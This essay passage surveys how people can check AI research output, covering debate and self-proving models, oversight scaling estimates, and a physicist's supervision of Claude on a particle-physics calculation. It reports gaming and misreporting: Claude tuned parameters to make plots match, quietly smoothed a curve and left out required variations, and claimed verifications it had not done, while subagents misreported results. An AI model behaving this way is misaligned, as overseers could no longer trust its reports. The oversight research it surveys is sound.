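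Readers also face a low base rate of success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and claims progress on 372. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,600 or so, reviewers who missed 2% of them would have accepted about 70 wrong proofs.

Other AI systems can help with the reading, but they miss errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI refereeing system that found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. The preprints may or may not belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.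 OSVerify can therefore catch errors that other reviewers miss, but these cases don't show how many errors it misses.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Interactive proof, a branch of computer science, studies how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The shuffled-network test is an example. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to machine learning. A self-proving model must usually give a correct answer and convince a fixed verifier of it. The verifier must almost never accept a wrong answer to any question, whoever gives it. Training can improve how often the model meets the first requirement, but the second doesn't depend on training.

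"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" describes a small transformer trained to find greatest common divisors and supply the two multipliers that prove the answer. After imitating accepted examples, it gave the right divisor about 99% of the time, but only about 60% of its answers came with a valid proof. Reinforcement learning against the verifier raised the share with valid proofs to about 78%. A separate model trained on examples that showed the intermediate steps reached 96%. The paper also proves that learning by imitation converges, under assumptions such as convexity that real networks don't satisfy.

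Training the self-proving model against its verifier was safe because no wrong answer could pass. In the digit task that Moya and colleagues used, wrong answers could pass, and the model learned to produce them almost exclusively. When a self-proving model fails, the user gets no verified answer, which may be inconvenient but isn't misleading. But building such a model requires a verifier that rejects every wrong answer, and nobody has designed one for most open-ended questions.

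### Debate when the specification is human judgement

Debate replaces the formal specification with human judgement. In a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), two AI systems argue for opposite answers until the dispute narrows to a point a person can judge. The original theory assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption for questions a person could answer by following a long but feasible procedure.

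One debater writes out every step of the procedure, perhaps a million of them. The other carries out the same steps and points to the first one where their results differ. A person judges only that step. If the person's judgements are consistent, an honest debater can always win with little more work than the procedure takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

When human judgements vary, the theorem must assume that the procedure is stable, meaning that changing every judgement's probability by a small amount δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The debate then needs about K² human judgements. K is analogous to a condition number, and a more sensitive procedure takes more human work to check.

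The theorem doesn't cover every argument, because the honest debater may have no feasible way to find the false step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after people had run into it in practice debates. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and supports this by splitting the possible divisors into two ranges and claiming that neither contains a divisor. If the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, the claim is false. The opponent can discover this with a quick standard test, but can't tell which range contains a divisor, and has almost no chance of guessing correctly through about a thousand successive splits. A judge could run the quick test too, but most research questions have no such shortcut.

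In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover–Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), the prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to identify the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step 99%. The prover can't gain by disputing any of these estimates, and if the steps were independent, there would be only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds.

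An honest prover with a correct 100-step argument faces the same estimates. It has to show that a step is 100% certain rather than 99%. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 300 clean human judgements. The theorem therefore assumes that every true claim has a stable argument, meaning its conclusion barely changes when the estimates shift slightly. For example, a conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence has a stable argument, because it remains almost certain when the certainty of each piece drops to 99%. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's.

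Numerical conditioning is easier to work with than the stability of an argument. An analyst can estimate a condition number from the equations before trusting an answer, and if it is large, calculating with more digits often helps. An argument's stability depends on how the prover chose to break up the claim, and no general method measures it for a research question. Extra precision in judging an argument has to come from more human judgements. Assuming stability also excludes many mathematical proofs, in which every step is necessary, although a proof assistant may be available for those.

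Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it, while AI judges did so 76% of the time with it and 48% without. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues fitted curves to the performance of models of different ability in four oversight games. They estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer, enough to win about ten of every eleven ordinary contests. The estimates were 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. These rates are estimates for the models and games studied, whereas a bound like Freivalds' would hold for any opponent.

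## What can be checked when an output has no specification?

Most research has no exact specification, but researchers can still check parts of it numerically. Harvard theoretical physicist Matthew Schwartz learned how much can be checked this way when he supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete physics calculation. He described the work in his March 2026 essay *Vibe Physics*.

Schwartz gave Claude only text prompts. He did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to paste in calculations by OpenAI's and Google's models. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

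The problem concerned the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The C-parameter describes the spray's shape with a number from 0, for two back-to-back jets, to 1, for particles spread evenly in all directions. Three particles can't produce a value above 3/4, so the simplest approximation predicts no values beyond that point. The next approximation contains terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. Claude had to add up the largest such terms from every order of approximation, which gives a finite curve.

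Within three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz then read it closely and questioned Claude about terms that looked wrong, such as a stray ln 3. He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors.

A later plot had the same problem. Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined variations in three energy scales (hard, jet and soft). Claude left out the hard variations as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The result looked just as Schwartz had hoped. When he discovered the changes, he concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

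### Knowing which check to ask for

Automatic checks could have caught both changes to the plot. Recomputing the curve from the draft's formula would have revealed the smoothing. Schwartz had specified the three variations, so a program could have checked that each was present. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), includes the hard variations, and its uncertainty band is about 15–20% either way just above C = 3/4.

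Standard tests in the field revealed other mistakes. The calculation splits the prediction into factors for the hard collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation. Each factor depends on an arbitrary energy scale, but the prediction must not, so the dependences have to cancel. In the paper, this requires γ_H = γ_J + γ_S, where each γ describes how one factor changes with the scale. The ln 3 terms in γ_H, γ_J and γ_S have coefficients of −2, −4 and +2 times the same constant, so they satisfy the equation (−2 = −4 + 2). In another test, the physicist switches off the summation and confirms that the formula reduces to the ordinary approximation.

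Schwartz had to tell Claude which tests to run. Each test then took about five minutes and revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. Choosing the tests required knowing which relations a correct answer must satisfy. An expert could write those relations down for the next calculation of this type, though a new type might need different ones.

The most serious error was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. A consistency test can reveal an error without locating it. Agreement with a simulation is also weak evidence if the AI has adjusted parameters to produce it.

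Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. He treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but still found a few terms that all of them had missed. Claude's own assurances were less useful because it sometimes reported verifying a result when it hadn't, and one of its "verification" documents contained coefficients that were not in the paper.

The version of the paper dated 7 January 2026 still has a small error in its formula for C as a sum over pairs of particles. For three particles of equal energy at 120 degrees to one another, the formula gives 1.5 × 3 × 0.75 / 9 = 0.375, but the correct value is 0.75. The factor of 1.5 should be 3. The error is probably harmless because the paper uses a different, correct formula for its three-particle calculations. Testing the formula on this one known case would have caught the error.

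### Research that ran correctly and still failed

Schwartz supplied the judgement that Claude lacked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked largely without such help. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

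One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented data. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time. An evaluator who only reran the code would probably have passed both papers.

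The table lists some of the original authors' criticisms and considers whether a numerical check could have found each fault.

| Criticism | Could a numerical check have found it? |
|---|---|
| The proposed alarm had an AUROC of 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but 0.60 on real ones | Yes, given real data |
| The agent rewrote a rival method instead of using its public code | It could have shown whether the two versions differ |
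| The agent measured traits by counting words typical of the text it had trained the model on | Only if someone doubted the measure and supplied another |
| The agent tried a few warning signals and concluded that no signal of that kind could work | Only by finding one that works |
| The new way of controlling traits had no clear advantage over an existing one | It could compare their performance, but not decide whether the research was worthwhile |

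AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that others would fail. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show that it could recognise a good paper, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

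Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. Another run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models.

### Why a correct calculation can misdescribe the world

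Even a close match with observations does not prove that a model is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By verification they meant establishing that the model is true, which is much harder than checking that a program solves its equations. Their reasons were that natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always affect them, and that different models can produce the same results.

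For example, the water level in a well near a river depends on the amount of rain that soaks into the ground divided by the rock's permeability. Suppose one model has 200 millimetres of rain soaking in each year, and another has 100 millimetres and rock that is half as permeable. Both predict the same water level, conserve water and satisfy their equations exactly. But water moves half as fast in the second model, so a pollutant would take twice as long to reach the river.

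The first model predicts a certain water level in the well. Finding that level doesn't prove the model right, because the second model predicts it too. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

Other modellers set a lower standard for validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some modellers call validation essential and others call it impossible. He treats a model as valid if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use. By that standard, both groundwater models could be valid for predicting water levels, but at most one could be valid for predicting pollution. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, use "verification" more narrowly to mean checking the code and its solutions. They argue that such checks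 can give a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. A user can know that a program solves its equations and have good evidence that it suits a particular job, without knowing that the model is true. But Rykiel's standard requires someone to state the job and the performance it needs, and people may disagree about both when the output is a research plan or policy advice.

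### Can a good record justify trust?

If nobody can check an output directly, a user might still trust it because the system's earlier outputs have usually been correct. Philosophers have debated this argument as it applies to computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that no human can examine every step of a large simulation, whereas mathematicians can often read through a proof. He called this problem epistemic opacity.

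In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argue that people may trust a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability comes from verification and validation, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán has since extended the view to a broader range of algorithms. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he and Karin Jongsma have also applied it to medical AI, arguing that some insight into how a black box works is not enough to justify trusting it.

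Humphreys objected that a rare error can be serious enough to undermine trust in a system with an excellent record. If a face-recognition program identifies the right suspect 999 times out of 1,000, the one error could send an innocent person to prison. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection, but even if the program counts as reliable, a court needs to know how much harm its errors do as well as how often they happen.

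*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a system must be able to justify believing its results, rather than assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* is about trust between scientists, who usually rely on work they can't check because they trust the people who vouch for it. It is unclear who can vouch for a system that nobody understands.

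Reliabilism suits a surrogate well because evaluators can use a trusted solver to check how often the surrogate has been right. To compile such a record for open-ended output, someone must decide which past outputs were correct, and evaluators of superhuman output can't make that judgement. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the record may describe an older system. A record on one task may not carry over to another. Claude was good at routine algebra, but that gave Schwartz no reason to trust its uncertainty bands.

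### Splitting a claim into parts

Breaking a large claim into smaller ones may give people something they can judge. *Recursive Oversight Decomposition* (2026) proposes this for scientific claims made by AI. Evaluators would examine how the system divides up the evidence as well as its final output, and would apply explicit completeness criteria meant to expose hidden assumptions. The proposal describes experiments in mathematics and biology but reports no results.

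Suppose an AI claims that a new drug will reduce heart attacks in older patients. It divides the claim into three parts: the drug lowers blood pressure, lower blood pressure reduces heart attacks, and the side effects are mild. Experts check all three and find them correct. The claim could still be false if the drug reacts badly with a medicine that many older patients take. Checking the three parts wouldn't reveal this interaction, because none of them covers it. An opponent in a debate might raise it, but only if the opponent knew about it.

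*Recursive Oversight Decomposition* also suggests using an ensemble of decompositions to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Comparing the models' lists of considerations gives a rough idea of how much they miss. If one model lists 12 considerations, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the lists contain 14, so perhaps one is missing. But the estimate assumes that the models work independently and that every consideration is equally easy to find. If both models learned from a medical literature that omits the interaction, the estimate would be too low.

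Someone still has to check the parts, and *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that current AI systems find only 21% of the errors in scientific manuscripts. If a manuscript has five errors and a system has a 21% chance of finding each, it will find at least one of them 69% of the time, but all five only about once in 2,400 manuscripts. Correcting everything the system found would usually leave several errors.

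Decomposition also starts from a claim somebody has chosen. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) defends formal methods because they reduce how much people have to oversee, but says people must still decide what counts as the right question. For example, an AI could prove every part of an argument that a city's new bridge will be safe, even if the city needed a ferry instead.

### Testing predictions by experiment

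An experiment can reveal an omission that nobody thought of. In a trial with enough older patients, the drug interaction would cause harm even if nobody had listed it. Experiments can also test the physics paper's predictions. However, according to the paper, relatively few collisions produce values of C near 3/4, and its uncertainty there is 15–20%, so a 5% error in the formula would probably go unnoticed.

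*RSI for Science* points out that empirical tests are noisy, slow and expensive, and sometimes destroy what they test. AI can also propose ideas far faster than laboratories can test them. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* describes a hypothetical agent that proposes 500 candidates to a laboratory that can properly test only five. It uses the term "validation debt" for the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much it has been checked.

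A quick test can narrow the list, but may not narrow it enough. Suppose 5 of the 500 candidates work, and the quick test passes all 5 and 10% of the others, or about 55 candidates in total. If the laboratory picks five of these at random for full testing, there is about a 60% chance that none will work.

An agent that learns from the quick test may make this worse, because it will tend to propose candidates that do well on the test, including ones that have only the property the test measures. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* therefore warns that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a real experiment, since an accurate measurement may still be a poor substitute for what the scientists want to know.

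Selective reporting can also make weak evidence look strong. As with repeated spot checks, an agent that tries enough analyses of a drug with no effect will probably find one that makes the drug look effective. A reader who sees only that analysis can't tell it from a planned test. A record of the agent's analyses would expose the problem, provided the agent couldn't leave any out.

### Waiting for outcomes

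Scientists have often settled questions that no one could answer at first, by seeing which ideas eventually solved real problems. Developers could judge AI the same way, by rewarding advice that works and predictions that come true. Outcomes can count against an idea even when every expert approved of it.

Outcomes also depend on luck, so one success or failure is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. An evaluator would need nearly 400 trials of each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time. That is feasible for the wording of a reminder letter, but a country can't run hundreds of trials of a pension system.

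Many outcomes also arrive too late to guide a decision, and a forecast for 2100 can't be scored in time to train this year's model. Prediction markets help a little, because they pay people for accurate forecasts and their prices are available before the event. But traders who bet on what would happen under a particular policy usually get their money back if the government rejects it, and nobody learns who was right.

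Some mistakes can't be undone. If an AI recommends releasing an insect with an altered gene that spreads through the wild population, people may not discover that the advice was wrong until the gene has spread. A small trial on an island could reveal some of the risks, but not those that depend on species found only on the mainland.

Even people who know all the outcomes may be unable to determine which plan is better. Suppose closing two small hospitals would save 30 lives a year through better surgery at a larger one, but 4,000 people would have to travel an extra hour for routine care. Researchers could measure both effects accurately and still disagree about whether to close the hospitals. Consistency tests could show that an AI weighs lives against travel differently in similar cases, but not what the weights should be.
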